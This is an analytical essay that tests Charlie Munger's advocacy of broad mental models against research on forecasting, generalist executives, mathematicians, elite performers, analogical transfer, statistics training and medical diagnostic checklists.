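Experts' education, years of experience and access to classified information had no significant link with accuracy, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Thinking style predicted accuracy best. Tetlock borrowed labels for two styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and try to explain everything with it, while foxes know many small things and improvise.

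Tetlock sorted the experts with a 13-item questionnaire. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* scores it from −54 (pure hedgehog) to 54 (pure fox). People identify themselves as one or the other in the item with the most weight, worth 7 points. Being eager to hear other opinions after making a decision adds 5 points. Disliking questions with many possible answers subtracts 6, and thinking that simple explanations of politics are within reach subtracts 5.

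None of the items is about what a person has studied, so an open-minded political scientist who had never opened a physics or psychology textbook could score as a fox. Munger might have scored in the middle, because he warned against relying on one model but also preferred the most fundamental explanation available. Tetlock's study is therefore good evidence about open-mindedness, but it is evidence about breadth of knowledge only if open-minded people also tend to know about more fields.

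These are some of the scores, on a composite scale where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's trend | 0.035 |
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.070 |

The models in the last row predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Their lead over the foxes (0.055) was larger than the foxes' lead over the hedgehogs (0.040). The models explained an average of 47 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the best foxes explained about 20 percent and the worst hedgehogs less than 7 percent.

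*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes world politics as a poor setting for algorithms, because the data are hard to quantify and comparable past cases are hard to identify. This is a reason to doubt that formulas should replace experts in politics, although some people cite Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* as proof that they should. Tetlock's experts also worked alone, and he and the journalist Dan Gardner acknowledge in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* that this is not the best way to forecast.

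The result that most supports Munger's view is that hedgehogs forecast worse inside their specialty than outside it, while foxes forecast better. Extra knowledge may have given hedgehogs more material for defending their one big idea, which is close to what Munger meant by the man-with-a-hammer tendency. But the best human forecasts came from foxes working in their own fields, so the study doesn't support doing without specialist knowledge.

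Foxes also learned more from surprises. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that after an unexpected result, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. If the evidence should have moved someone from 80 percent confidence to 30, a typical fox would have stopped at around 50 and a typical hedgehog at around 70.

But openness could also hurt accuracy. Tetlock had some experts think through a range of possible futures before forecasting, an exercise that consultants recommend for opening people's minds. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't suit them, and their scores stayed the same. The foxes took the scenarios seriously, and their scores got worse because they gave too much weight to unlikely ones. Someone who runs through 90 mental models before each decision faces the same risk.

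Tetlock could not assign people to be foxes, so some other trait may explain why their forecasts were better. For example, cautious people avoid extreme forecasts, which can by itself improve calibration. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because the foxes were also better at discrimination.

### Top generalists against domain experts

In 2011 Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others entered a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. It also beat a prediction market, where people trade bets whose prices serve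 as probabilities, by 25 or 30 percent. The market's traders were professional analysts with access to classified information.

The fox's advantage looked smaller in this tournament. The Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers a new fox–hedgehog questionnaire, scored from 1 (fox) to 7 (hedgehog). In a 2015 analysis, Mellers and colleagues found that intelligence, political knowledge and frequent updating each predicted accuracy better than the fox–hedgehog score. One reason may be that people who volunteer to have their forecasts graded are fairly similar. The average score was 3.81 with a standard deviation of only 0.52, so the sample probably contained few extreme hedgehogs.

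The victory over the intelligence analysts is poor evidence that clever amateurs beat experts, though it became famous as proof of this. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), accepted that superforecasting teams do better than large crowds and simple statistical rules, but treated whether they beat experts as a separate question. The 25 or 30 percent gap is between the project's best formula for combining forecasts and the analysts' market. When the project ran its own market, the difference from the analysts' market was small. Classified markets also have few traders, which makes their prices less reliable. A good part of the gap probably came from better averaging.

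*Can policymakers trust forecasters*, a later review by the Washington think tank IFP, concluded from a handful of studies that the top forecasters seem slightly better than domain experts. Warren Hatch, who runs the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected that most of the research cited in Leech and Yagudin's review didn't include superforecasters. That is a fair complaint, but it also means that the best-known comparison with intelligence analysts can't support claims about superforecasters. Hatch prefers to combine superforecasters with experts, an approach his company sells.

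Better evidence has since come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Between June and October 2022, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters forecast nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence and other threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer-term questions had answers. The institute reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

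Experts and superforecasters could also both be badly wrong. One question asked whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The squared errors are 0.84 and 0.95, so the specialists did somewhat better, though both forecasts were poor.

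Some of the questions still open will not show which group forecasts better either. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, as the institute notes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Their forecasts on this question will therefore be about equally accurate.

Matching the experts is still impressive for people without a career in the subject. But the institute chose the superforecasters for their past accuracy and the experts for their knowledge of a subject. Because the tournament compared proven forecasters with people who might never have had a forecast scored, it doesn't show what breadth contributed. The participants also had an incentive to persuade one another, so the generalists could learn a good deal from the experts they argued with and might have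 done worse without them.

Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviewed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. A weapons program needs reactors, enriched uranium and years of work, so perhaps a specialist has more evidence to work with than someone predicting when a country will break up.

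The specialists' edge was somewhat fragile. It grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had occurred. They also acknowledge that their samples were small, the forecasters were rushed and their definition of expertise was crude. They counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training and saw the topic as central to their work.

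In the same paper, Tetlock and colleagues correct the popular exaggeration that the 2005 book found experts to be no better than chimps throwing darts. The book actually found that experts struggled to beat well-informed outsiders from other fields.

The researchers also describe arithmetic that a specialist might not know. If the yearly risk of some event is 1 percent and the years are independent, the risk over 100 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. People who add up the yearly risks get 100 percent, and people who average them get 1 percent. An expert on uranium enrichment could judge the yearly risk well and still give a badly wrong answer for the century. Munger had this sort of gap in mind when he said that a profession's doctrine works better with a few ideas from outside it.

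### Generalist chief executives

Unlike forecasting tournaments, which reward only accuracy, business careers reward many things besides good judgment. In 2013 the finance researchers Cláudia Custódio, Miguel Ferreira and Pedro Matos published a study of the résumés of chief executives at 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies between 1993 and 2007. They scored the breadth of each executive's experience by the number of past positions, companies and industries, whether the executive had already run another company, and whether they had worked for a conglomerate. Executives in the broader half earned 19 percent more than the others, or nearly $1 million more a year. The premium was largest when a company replaced a specialist with a generalist from outside.

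Pay is a doubtful measure of judgment. A manager who has worked in four industries can get offers from all four, and a board that wants to keep that manager has to match those offers. Struggling companies may also pay extra for an outsider willing to take on a restructuring. The researchers found a higher pay premium for complex tasks such as restructurings and acquisitions. This could be because breadth is useful in those tasks, but it could also be because they are unpleasant.

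In 2019 the same researchers reported that companies with generalist chief executives produced more patents. Innovative companies might simply prefer to hire generalists, so the researchers also used differences in how strictly American states enforced noncompete agreements, which affect how easily managers can change employers and become generalists. The link with patents remained. One of their explanations was that generalists know about technology outside the company's current business, which fits Munger's case for broad knowledge. Another was that generalists take bigger risks because they can find work elsewhere if a project fails. This second explanation doesn't require them to have better judgment.

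This kind of breadth is also very different from a latticework. Someone who moves from a railroad to a bank learns about railroads and banks, but perhaps nothing about psychology or physics. Goizueta was clearly a specialist by the researchers' measure, because he had worked for Coca-Cola since 1954. His record could support either side, since he approved New Coke but otherwise ran the company very well.

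### When a field moves quickly

Pure mathematics provides the cleanest test of specialists against generalists. The Soviet Union had some of the world's best mathematicians but stopped them from publishing abroad or working with foreigners. When it began to collapse in 1989, decades of their results became available in the West almost at once. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then a Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had already done a lot of work on such problems.

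Soviet mathematicians had been much stronger in some areas, such as integral equations, than in others. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used this difference to ask who benefits when a field suddenly speeds up. They followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000 and measured each one's breadth before the collapse with this index:

Diversification = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares of papers in each of 33 subfields)

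Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who split their papers equally between two scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.29. The researchers called people who scored 0 specialists and people in the top tenth, who scored above 0.29, generalists.

They measured output by counting each paper as one plus its later citations. In areas that the Soviet results barely affected, specialists' output fell by about 22 percent relative to generalists' after 1989. In the most affected areas, specialists did 83 percent better than that baseline, for a net gain of about 43 percent on generalists (0.78 × 1.83 = 1.43). Generalists there did 37 percent worse than generalists in the barely affected areas, even though everyone had the same new results to work with.

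The researchers argue that specialists can absorb new work in their own area quickly, while generalists struggle to keep up with several areas at once. In a slow-moving field, specialists gradually run out of new combinations of ideas, and ideas from elsewhere become more valuable. Part of the specialists' gain in fast-moving fields came from attracting more co-authors, which would have raised their output even if their own ideas had been no better.

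Selection is less of a problem here than in the other comparisons, because the mathematicians had chosen their specialties before anyone knew what would happen. Generalists had published more before 1989, partly because anyone who writes more papers is more likely to have written one in a second subfield. The researchers therefore matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar publication records, and the results were slightly stronger. The pattern also held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs doesn't explain it.

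The study's design is strong, but it measures very little breadth. A "generalist" might be someone who works on both algebra and geometry, so the results don't show whether an investor should read biology. They give a reason to doubt that breadth is always an advantage, a doubt Munger rarely raised in his talks. If the pattern applied to business, breadth would be most useful in settled industries like soft drinks or insurance and least useful in fast-moving ones like high technology, which Munger and Buffett mostly avoided.

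Teodoridis and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment that supports Munger's warning about the man with a hammer. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The same long method solved all of them. He then gave them puzzles that also had a much shorter solution. None of the people who had done the whole series found it. In another group, which did the same series but was then warned to be careful, more than 60 percent did. A few words of warning were enough to help most of that group, who didn't need to learn another discipline.

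Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis report in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* that after 1990, as new results flooded in, mathematicians in the subfields with the most Soviet work became more specialized and wrote papers in larger teams. A team can cover many subjects even if each member knows only one or two. Munger wanted each person to combine knowledge from many subjects, and the mathematicians' habits suggest that this gets harder as each subject grows.

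### Early breadth among top performers

The most dramatic recent claims for breadth come from a review in *Science* by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025). *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous opera composers. Compared with people just below their level, the very best had usually progressed more slowly when young, practiced their own discipline less, and spent more time on other things.

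World-class athletes had on average practiced two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had more experience outside their own discipline than scientists who had won national prizes. Among 911 operas by 59 composers, the successful ones tended to be by composers who had written fewer earlier operas in the same genre but more works across all genres.

The best had more outside practice than the nearly best, by 0.51 standard deviations in sport, 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music. A gap of half a standard deviation means that about 69 percent of the top group had more outside practice than the average person in the group below.

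Newspapers and parents took most notice of another figure, that nearly 90 percent of young stars and adult stars are different people. Early success can still be a strong predictor of adult success when the overlap is that small. According to the review, 18 percent of athletes who compete internationally as juniors go on to do so as adults, and 28 percent of international adults had done so as juniors. In a country with 100,000 young athletes, 1,000 of them junior internationals, those rates would mean that 180 of the 1,000 succeed as adults, along with about 463 of the other 99,000. Only 180 of the 1,463 stars, or 12 percent, would be stars at both ages. Yet a junior international would be almost 40 times as likely as any other young athlete to become an adult one. Güllich and colleagues make the same point with an odds ratio of 49 from real data.

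The more serious dispute is over their claim that, among the very best adults, early success goes with *lower* peak performance. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised the possibility that this came from "conditioning on a collider", and gave the example of short players doing well in the NBA. Height helps in basketball, but a short man gets into the NBA only if he is exceptionally skilled, so among NBA players height may look useless or even harmful.

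The same thing can happen with early success. Imagine 1,000 athletes, 100 of them childhood stars. Forty of the stars become excellent adults, compared with 90 of the other 900, so the stars are four times as likely to become excellent. A national squad admits every excellent adult, plus the other 60 former stars because coaches remember them. On that squad, all 90 late developers are excellent, but only 40 percent of the former stars are. A researcher who studied only the squad would conclude that early success is bad for athletes.

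The researcher Michel Nivard argued that the review went wrong in this way. In a passage quoted in *Selektions bias* (2025), on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, he calls the negative link among elite performers "the mechanical consequence of selection". The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of an early advantage. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026) cautions parents that the review doesn't show that early success or specialization holds a child back.

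Güllich and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, replying that a narrow range of ability among top performers couldn't explain a negative link. They are right in a simple model, where choosing people purely by their adult results would shrink a positive link without reversing it. But in the squad example, the link reverses because early fame helps some people get in. The same could easily happen with scientists, because Nobel Prize nominations depend partly on reputation. It is less obvious for chess players, who earn their rankings by winning games, but the chess comparison involves only 15 players who reached the world's top three and nine who ranked fourth to tenth, too few to settle the question.

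The finding about breadth has other problems. A child with unusual athletic talent can play three sports well and still reach the top in one of them, so talent may explain both the variety and the success. In science, biographers are more likely to have recorded that a Nobel laureate painted or played the violin than that an ordinary professor did.

Even if early breadth helps, only one of the three explanations that Güllich and colleagues suggest resembles Munger's. It is that varied experience may make people more flexible learners who recognize patterns across problems. The other two are that it may help people find the discipline that suits them, and that it may protect them from injury and burnout. Someone who tries tennis, rowing and fencing before choosing fencing can benefit from having found the right sport, even if tennis taught them nothing about fencing.

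### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has a more basic objection to people who range widely. In a 2019 paper, he called it "epistemic trespassing" when experts in one field judge questions in another where they lack competence. He argued that trespassers often lack the knowledge they would need to notice their mistakes. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel prizes and then spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. Later trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit for cancer patients.

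Ballantyne also pointed out that many important questions belong to several fields at once. Changing Coke's formula involved flavor, psychology, advertising and bottling contracts. No specialist had mastered all four, so whoever made the decision would be trespassing in at least one field. He discussed some excuses that trespassers might offer, including that the other field has no important evidence on the question or that their own skills carry over to it. Either excuse can be true, but a person needs to know something about the other field to tell whether it is.

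Psychologists have found that people are poor judges of what they know. In 2015 Stavroula Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning gave people a list of financial terms and asked how familiar they were with each. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", did not exist. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms. Warning people that some terms were fake didn't remove the effect.

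In this study, people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed mainly about biology, so it does not show that experts overrate themselves outside their own field, as writers sometimes suggest. The finding is still awkward for Munger, because a person who has read one introductory book on each of a dozen subjects may feel knowledgeable about all of them, and so overclaim about all of them. In another of the experiments, some people took an easy geography quiz, which made them feel good at geography without teaching them any. They then claimed to know more nonexistent places than people who had taken a hard quiz.

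Munger thought that relying wholly on specialists was dangerous too, because their incentives and blind spots affect their advice. He liked to tell the story of a surgeon in Lincoln, Nebraska, who for years sent bushel baskets of healthy gallbladders to the hospital's pathology laboratory. Munger asked another doctor whether the surgeon had done it for the money. The doctor said no, the surgeon sincerely believed that the gallbladder was the source of all medical evil, and that anyone who loved their patients would take it out as fast as possible.

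Munger therefore advised people to learn the basics of an adviser's trade and check what they hear, as he had done when he overruled the two sets of engineers. This is a much more modest use of breadth than outthinking the experts, and it is easier to defend because asking a surgeon a good question takes less knowledge than performing the operation. But even in Munger's story, only someone who could tell a healthy gallbladder from a diseased one could spot the problem. A patient who knew a little physics and psychology might have wrongly suspected the surgeon's motives, and would still have needed a second doctor.

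People with broad knowledge can have incentives and blind spots too. Munger offered the University of California, Santa Barbara, $200 million toward a dormitory on the condition that the building follow his design. In 2021 Dennis McFadden, an architect who had advised the university for about 15 years, resigned from its design review committee in protest at the mostly windowless plan. The university had a financial reason to side with Munger over the architect, and it did so for two more years.

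## Do general concepts carry over to new problems?

Munger's remedy for mistakes like New Coke was better education. But an idea from a lecture can help a company only if an executive thinks of it years later, without being told which subject the problem belongs to. Psychologists have found that people often fail to apply an idea to a new problem even a few minutes after learning it. Some training does carry over, and training in statistics has done so more reliably than most.

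### The general and the tumor

The best-known experiments use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. Strong rays would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

In 1980 the psychologists Gick and Holyoak first gave students a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on every road will explode if a large force passes over them. He splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time. These are results from several of the experiments, counting partly correct answers:

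| What the students had | Found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| The general's story to reread, with a hint to use it | 76% |
| Three memorized stories, with a hint that one might help | 92% |
| Three memorized stories, no hint | 20% |
| Only the general's story, memorized, no hint | 41% |

The two groups that memorized three stories remembered the general's equally well. Most of the students without a hint therefore had the right idea in memory and didn't think of using it. Suppose that students who think of the story solve the puzzle 92 percent of the time and that the rest solve it 8 percent of the time. If r is the share who think of it, then:

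0.92r + 0.08(1 − r) = 0.20

This gives r = 0.14, so only about one student in seven thought of a story they had just memorized. The groups were small (12 and 15 students), but later studies found a similar pattern. Pedone (2001) reports that typically about 10 percent of people succeed without a story, about 30 percent succeed with one, and roughly another 50 percent succeed after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped.

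Retrieval was probably not Coca-Cola's main problem, because its researchers did think to ask customers whether a change would upset them. But Munger's general remedy depends on retrieval. An executive working alone has to think of the relevant concept without the hint a colleague would give by asking whether social proof matters.

The story also led students to propose fewer other solutions. Having one good model produced a mild form of Munger's man-with-a-hammer tendency. Students who read the story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for students who had no story. Only 2 percent of those who read it suggested protecting the healthy tissue directly, for example with a shield, compared with 28 percent of the others.

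People can also transfer the wrong idea. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and about half proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another. Of these students, 42 percent later suggested spreading the rays over time, compared with 14 percent of the rest. That treatment would fail because it affects the tumor and the healthy tissue equally.

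### Comparing two cases

People tend to be reminded of things that look similar on the surface. "All that glitters is not gold" means much the same as "don't judge a book by its cover", but it usually reminds people of "every cloud has a silver lining". Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner use this example in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* to argue that most failures of learning happen because people can't retrieve the right knowledge when they need it.

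A 2003 study tested a remedy on business students and sales managers. They had to learn the idea of a contingent contract, in which two sides who disagree about the future let the terms depend on what happens. For example, a city and a company building a power plant couldn't agree on the price of electricity because they expected different oil prices, so they tied the price of electricity to the price of oil.

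Pairs of participants read two short cases with this kind of solution, one about a shipment of goods and the other about two brothers inheriting a farm. Some pairs analyzed the cases one at a time, and others had to say what the two had in common. Everyone then negotiated a new deal that did not resemble either case.

| Training | Negotiations that produced a contingent contract | Average value of the deal |
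|---|---|---|
| Compared the two cases | 40% | $4.76 million |
| Analyzed them separately | 22% | $4.28 million |
| None | 23% | $4.19 million |

The difference between 40 and 22 percent narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. However, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) had already found a larger advantage in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*. Business students who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy as those who had not.

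People who studied two good cases separately did no better than people who had studied nothing. This suggests that reading Munger's stories one at a time is a poor way to absorb the principles. Someone who wanted to learn about deprival from New Coke would probably learn more by comparing it with the Miami detergent ban and asking what the two share. But even the participants who compared cases failed to use the idea in 60 percent of their negotiations, which came just after the training.

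People given a single story rarely applied its lesson to a new puzzle without a hint, even when the experimenter had spelled the lesson out, according to Needham and Begg (1991). Two stories worked better in one experiment. But the benefit disappeared when Spencer and Weisberg had a new experimenter present the puzzle in different ink and a different typeface, which are smaller changes than those between a lecture hall and a boardroom.

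In an experiment by Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), three stories helped more than one, but only if people made specific comparisons between them. After many such studies, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) called comparing examples the best-established way to help people recall an idea in a new setting.

### Statistics outside the classroom

The evidence for Munger's idea is much stronger when the concept is statistical. For *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample is usually a better guide to a population than a small one. In a session of about 25 minutes, people read an explanation, watched the experimenter draw gumballs from an urn, and worked through three examples.

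They then answered 15 questions about everyday life. In one, a student choosing between two colleges makes a brief visit and gets an impression that contradicts what friends at the colleges say. The friends have seen much more, so their experience is the larger sample. Untrained people used statistical reasoning in 42 percent of their answers, and fully trained people in 64 percent. Learning only the rule or only the examples raised the figure to about 55 percent, while a one-sentence definition had almost no effect.

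The training also worked across subjects. All three examples concerned measurable things, yet they helped just as much with questions about personal impressions. The training did not lead people to apply the law everywhere. On the three questions where misuse was a noticeable problem, trained people misapplied it about 16 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for untrained people.

However, trained people read in the test booklet that the law of large numbers might be helpful. The same kind of hint made the tumor puzzle easy, so the experiment shows that people can apply the idea to new subjects, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

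Another of the experiments left out the hint. A caller phoned male students from an introductory statistics course and asked them, as part of a survey about sports, why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The statistical answer is that the winner was probably lucky as well as good, and is unlikely to be as lucky again. Sixteen percent of the students called in the first week of the course gave this kind of answer, compared with 37 percent of those called in the last week.

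This is close to the evidence Munger needs, because the students didn't know the survey was connected with the course. A second question, about batting averages, showed a similar gain, from 50 to 70 percent. But two others showed none, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why. The course had also only just finished, so the experiment doesn't show what the students would remember at age 50. Even so, students used a concept from an introductory course in an ordinary conversation about baseball, which is evidence against the view that abstract ideas never transfer.

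Longer training had larger effects in some fields. For *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested University of Michigan graduate students when they started and again two years later. In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen 12 percent. The best reply is that it fell 18 percent in the two most similar nearby cities. Coca-Cola's managers needed the same reasoning in May 1985, when their rise in sales looked good but Pepsi was claiming a bigger one.

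Students of psychology and medicine improved on such questions, and students of law and chemistry did not. Law students did get better at working out when someone has broken a rule, which is a large part of what lawyers do. Lehman and colleagues then repeated the comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), using separate groups of first-year and third-year students:

| Field at UCLA | First-year score | Third-year score |
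|---|---|---|
| Social-science branches of psychology | 40.5% | 64.2% |
| Natural-science branches of psychology | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Chemistry | 29.0% | 33.8% |

Only the first change is statistically significant. The groups were small, with 15 third-year students in the social-science branches and nine in the natural-science branches.

The chemistry result is awkward for Munger, who ranked chemistry among the most trustworthy disciplines. Chemists learn much that is true, rigorous and fundamental, but in the early years they rarely deal with uncertain causes, so they get little practice at the reasoning that business decisions and most everyday problems require.

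Both kinds of psychologist learn statistics and experimental design, but those who study personality or child development apply these ideas every day to the behavior of ordinary people, while those who study physiology mostly don't. Lehman and colleagues think this explains the difference between the two groups. If they are right, people need to practice a concept on problems like the ones they will face later, not just pass the course.

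### Short courses in judgment

The Good Judgment Project gave some of its volunteer forecasters less than an hour of training. The training covered general ideas, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, and advice about politics, such as considering what powerful people want. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that, over four years, trained volunteers had error scores 6 to 11 percent lower than untrained ones.

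That is a modest gain for any single forecast. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that happens has a squared error of (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09. Cutting this by a tenth gives 0.081, the error of a 71.5 percent forecast. But the training took only an hour, the project assigned people to it at random, and the benefit appeared every year. The main limit is that the volunteers always knew they were forecasting and had to write down a number. An executive approving a new formula may not notice that the decision involves a forecast.

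In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge published a test without that prompt. In it, 290 graduate students played a computer game designed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Players searched for a missing person and received feedback on the biased judgments they made along the way. Some played before an apparently unrelated assignment, and others after it.

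The assignment was a business case about whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. It was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers looked at the flights with damaged seals and neglected the flights without damage. Students who had already played the game were 29 percent less likely to choose the biased solution. Who played first depended on the course timetable rather than a random draw, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The result is still unusually good evidence that a general lesson can change a later decision when nobody mentions the lesson.

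Most research on bias training is less encouraging. In 2021 Johan Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had checked whether the benefits last or transfer. They found 12, only one of which had tested transfer to a different setting. A 2025 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined 54 randomized trials of lessons meant to reduce students' biases. It found an average benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Such gains can also look more useful than they are when the test closely resembles the lesson.

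Training can also improve people's explanations more than their decisions. Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, found that teaching the law of large numbers removed bias only from people's written justifications. Someone who learns to explain decisions better without making better ones has picked up some of what Munger called chauffeur knowledge.

Some abstract subjects barely transfer. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier research in which a full course in formal logic failed to improve people's answers to a standard puzzle about if-then rules. A brief lesson on obligations did help, especially with realistic versions of the puzzle, such as checking whether arriving passengers have had a required vaccination. People already know about obligations from daily life, so the lesson clarified something they partly understood. The same is true of the law of large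 numbers, and perhaps of social proof.

Teachers and companies have claimed that chess, music and memory exercises make people better at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics. People who learn chess do get better at chess, but when the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of such training, they found that the better the study, the smaller the benefit to unrelated tasks. The benefit was close to zero when the comparison group also did something new and engaging.

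These reviews are strong evidence against the idea that studying any hard subject improves the mind in general. They are weaker evidence against Munger's approach, because he wanted people to learn particular ideas and use them. Someone who understands compound interest can calculate the cost of a loan without being any more intelligent than before. But Munger's followers sometimes claim that wide reading makes a person a better thinker in general, and the reviews don't support that.

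### Doctors and their checklists

Medicine provides the closest test of general concepts against knowledge of a particular field. Doctors make diagnoses under uncertainty, and researchers can give them cases with known answers. Since the 1990s many medical educators have taught a list of biases much like Munger's. It includes availability bias, which is judging something likely because it comes easily to mind, and premature closure, which is accepting a diagnosis too early.

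Teaching people lists of biases has mostly had disappointing results. In a trial that Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues reported in 2014, medical students who learned about common biases and how to check for them did no better on test cases than students who hadn't.

A year earlier, Taro Shimizu and colleagues had compared two checklists. The general one asked medical students to review their own thinking, and the other listed diseases that could cause the patient's symptoms. On difficult cases, students who used the list of diseases made more correct diagnoses, but the general checklist did not help. A student who has never considered a blood clot in the lung gains little from a reminder to consider alternatives, but will see it on a list that includes it.

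In the most informative experiment, published in 2020, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues recruited 91 doctors training in internal medicine at Brazilian hospitals. Some practiced distinguishing between diseases that cause jaundice, and the others practiced with diseases that cause chronic diarrhea. They compared the possible diagnoses for each case and received feedback. A week later, the researchers made one disease, either viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, come easily to the doctors' minds. All the doctors then diagnosed cases that resembled these two diseases but were something else.

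| Average score (from 0 to 1) | Had practiced with these symptoms | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resembling the disease the doctors had in mind | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cases resembling the other disease | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The doctors who had practiced with the relevant symptoms resisted the bias, and the others did not. Nobody had taught either group about availability bias. The first group had learned which findings rule out an obvious but wrong diagnosis. They had not become more accurate in general, since the difference in the second row is small enough to be chance.

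The experiment used written cases, and even the better score was only 0.40. It had no group that learned about biases instead, so it can't show directly that medical knowledge works better than psychology. But together with the two earlier trials, it suggests that apparent flaws in reasoning may often be gaps in knowledge. Munger drew the opposite lesson from New Coke, where he thought very knowledgeable people lacked a little psychology.

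A 2022 meta-analysis by Justine Staal and colleagues found that checklists and similar aids improved medical diagnosis by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. That could matter in a large hospital, where a small change affects many patients.

Doctors also have trouble identifying biases reliably. In 2017 Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked physicians interested in diagnostic error to identify biases in case histories. The physicians found about twice as many when the ending implied that the diagnosis had been wrong, and they often disagreed about which biases were present. Even specialists who know the biases well can therefore find errors because they already know that something went wrong, as Munger may have done with New Coke.

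### What a useful checklist needs

Munger's insistence on checklists is a sensible answer to the retrieval problem. A person who has to read "social proof" before every big decision doesn't need to think of it unprompted, so the checklist serves the same purpose as the experimenter's hint. His demand for constant practice also fits the evidence better than the idea that reading a book on mental models is enough. A lack of practice may partly explain why Chin's years of reading did so little for him.

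However, the hint in the tumor experiment was much more specific than Munger's checklist. It pointed to three stories at most, and the students knew that one of them probably helped. Munger's checklist has about 90 ideas. Spending two minutes on each would take three hours, and people would soon start skimming.

A checklist also can't show people whether an idea fits a problem. Fong and colleagues found that people used statistical reasoning on 75 percent of questions with an obvious element of chance, such as slot machines, but on only 33 percent of questions about personal impressions. When they did use it, they used it about equally well on both kinds of question. The hard part was recognizing that a statistical idea applied, and this was hardest for judgments about people, where Munger's psychology is supposed to help most.

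Knowing the business makes it easier to recognize when a general concept applies. An executive who has watched bottlers and customers for years may see at once that if a tenth of a focus group is angry, a tenth of the country could be too. Someone who knows only the definition of social proof has to guess whether it matters more than habit, price or the new taste.

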